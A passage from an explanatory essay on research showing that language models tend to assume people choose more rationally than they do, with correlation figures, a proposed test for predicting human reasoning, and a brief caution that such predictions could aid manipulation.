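Models would need a realistic picture of people to do this, but those from 2024 often expected people to be too rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. A typical problem might offer a guaranteed $5 or a 60% chance of $10. The second option is worth $6 on average (0.6 × $10), so a person who maximised expected value would take it, but many people prefer the guaranteed $5.

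The researchers had data on 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with people's actual choices and with the expected-value rule. These are some of the rank correlations:

| | With people's choices | With the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024), direct | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 0.64 | 0.93 |
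| GPT-4o (2024), direct | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 0.61 | 0.94 |

With chain-of-thought, the models predicted that people would nearly always follow the rule. For GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought improved the correlation with people only slightly and raised the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

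Part of the gap comes from the method, because each chain-of-thought prediction was a single gamble and couldn't match a 60–40 split among people. But the results were similar when the researchers asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on inferring preferences from choices. Someone who picks one sweet over two others together probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. The models compared 47 such choices, and the researchers used the comparisons to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a reasoner who assumes that others choose rationally.

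People expect others to be more rational than they really are, and GPT-4o's responses reflected the same assumption. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of behavioural alignment, matching what people do and matching what people expect. They suggest training separate models for the two, since a model that simulates study participants should reproduce human reasoning shortcuts, while an assistant should usually avoid them.

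These experiments involved gambles and sweets, so models may be better or worse at predicting how people reason about causes. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles, so the models may have been no worse at it than people are. Newer models may also have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) came much closer to human answers in *CogGym* when it estimated how a group would respond than when it answered for itself. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models make more rationally consistent choices if they reason before answering. If a model predicts people's choices by working out what it would choose itself, better reasoning could make its predictions worse.

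Researchers could use the collider as a simple test of both abilities. They could give a model the headache example with all its numbers and ask how likely flu is in someone who has been drinking, without saying whether that person has a headache. They could then ask what most people would say. A model with both abilities would answer 50% to the first question and, if people given the same numbers still linked the two causes, somewhat more to the second.

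Collins and colleagues warn that an accurate picture of human mistakes can also help someone mislead or manipulate people. The seller of a useless drug could use the system that predicts a doctor's illusion to choose which patient records to show her.
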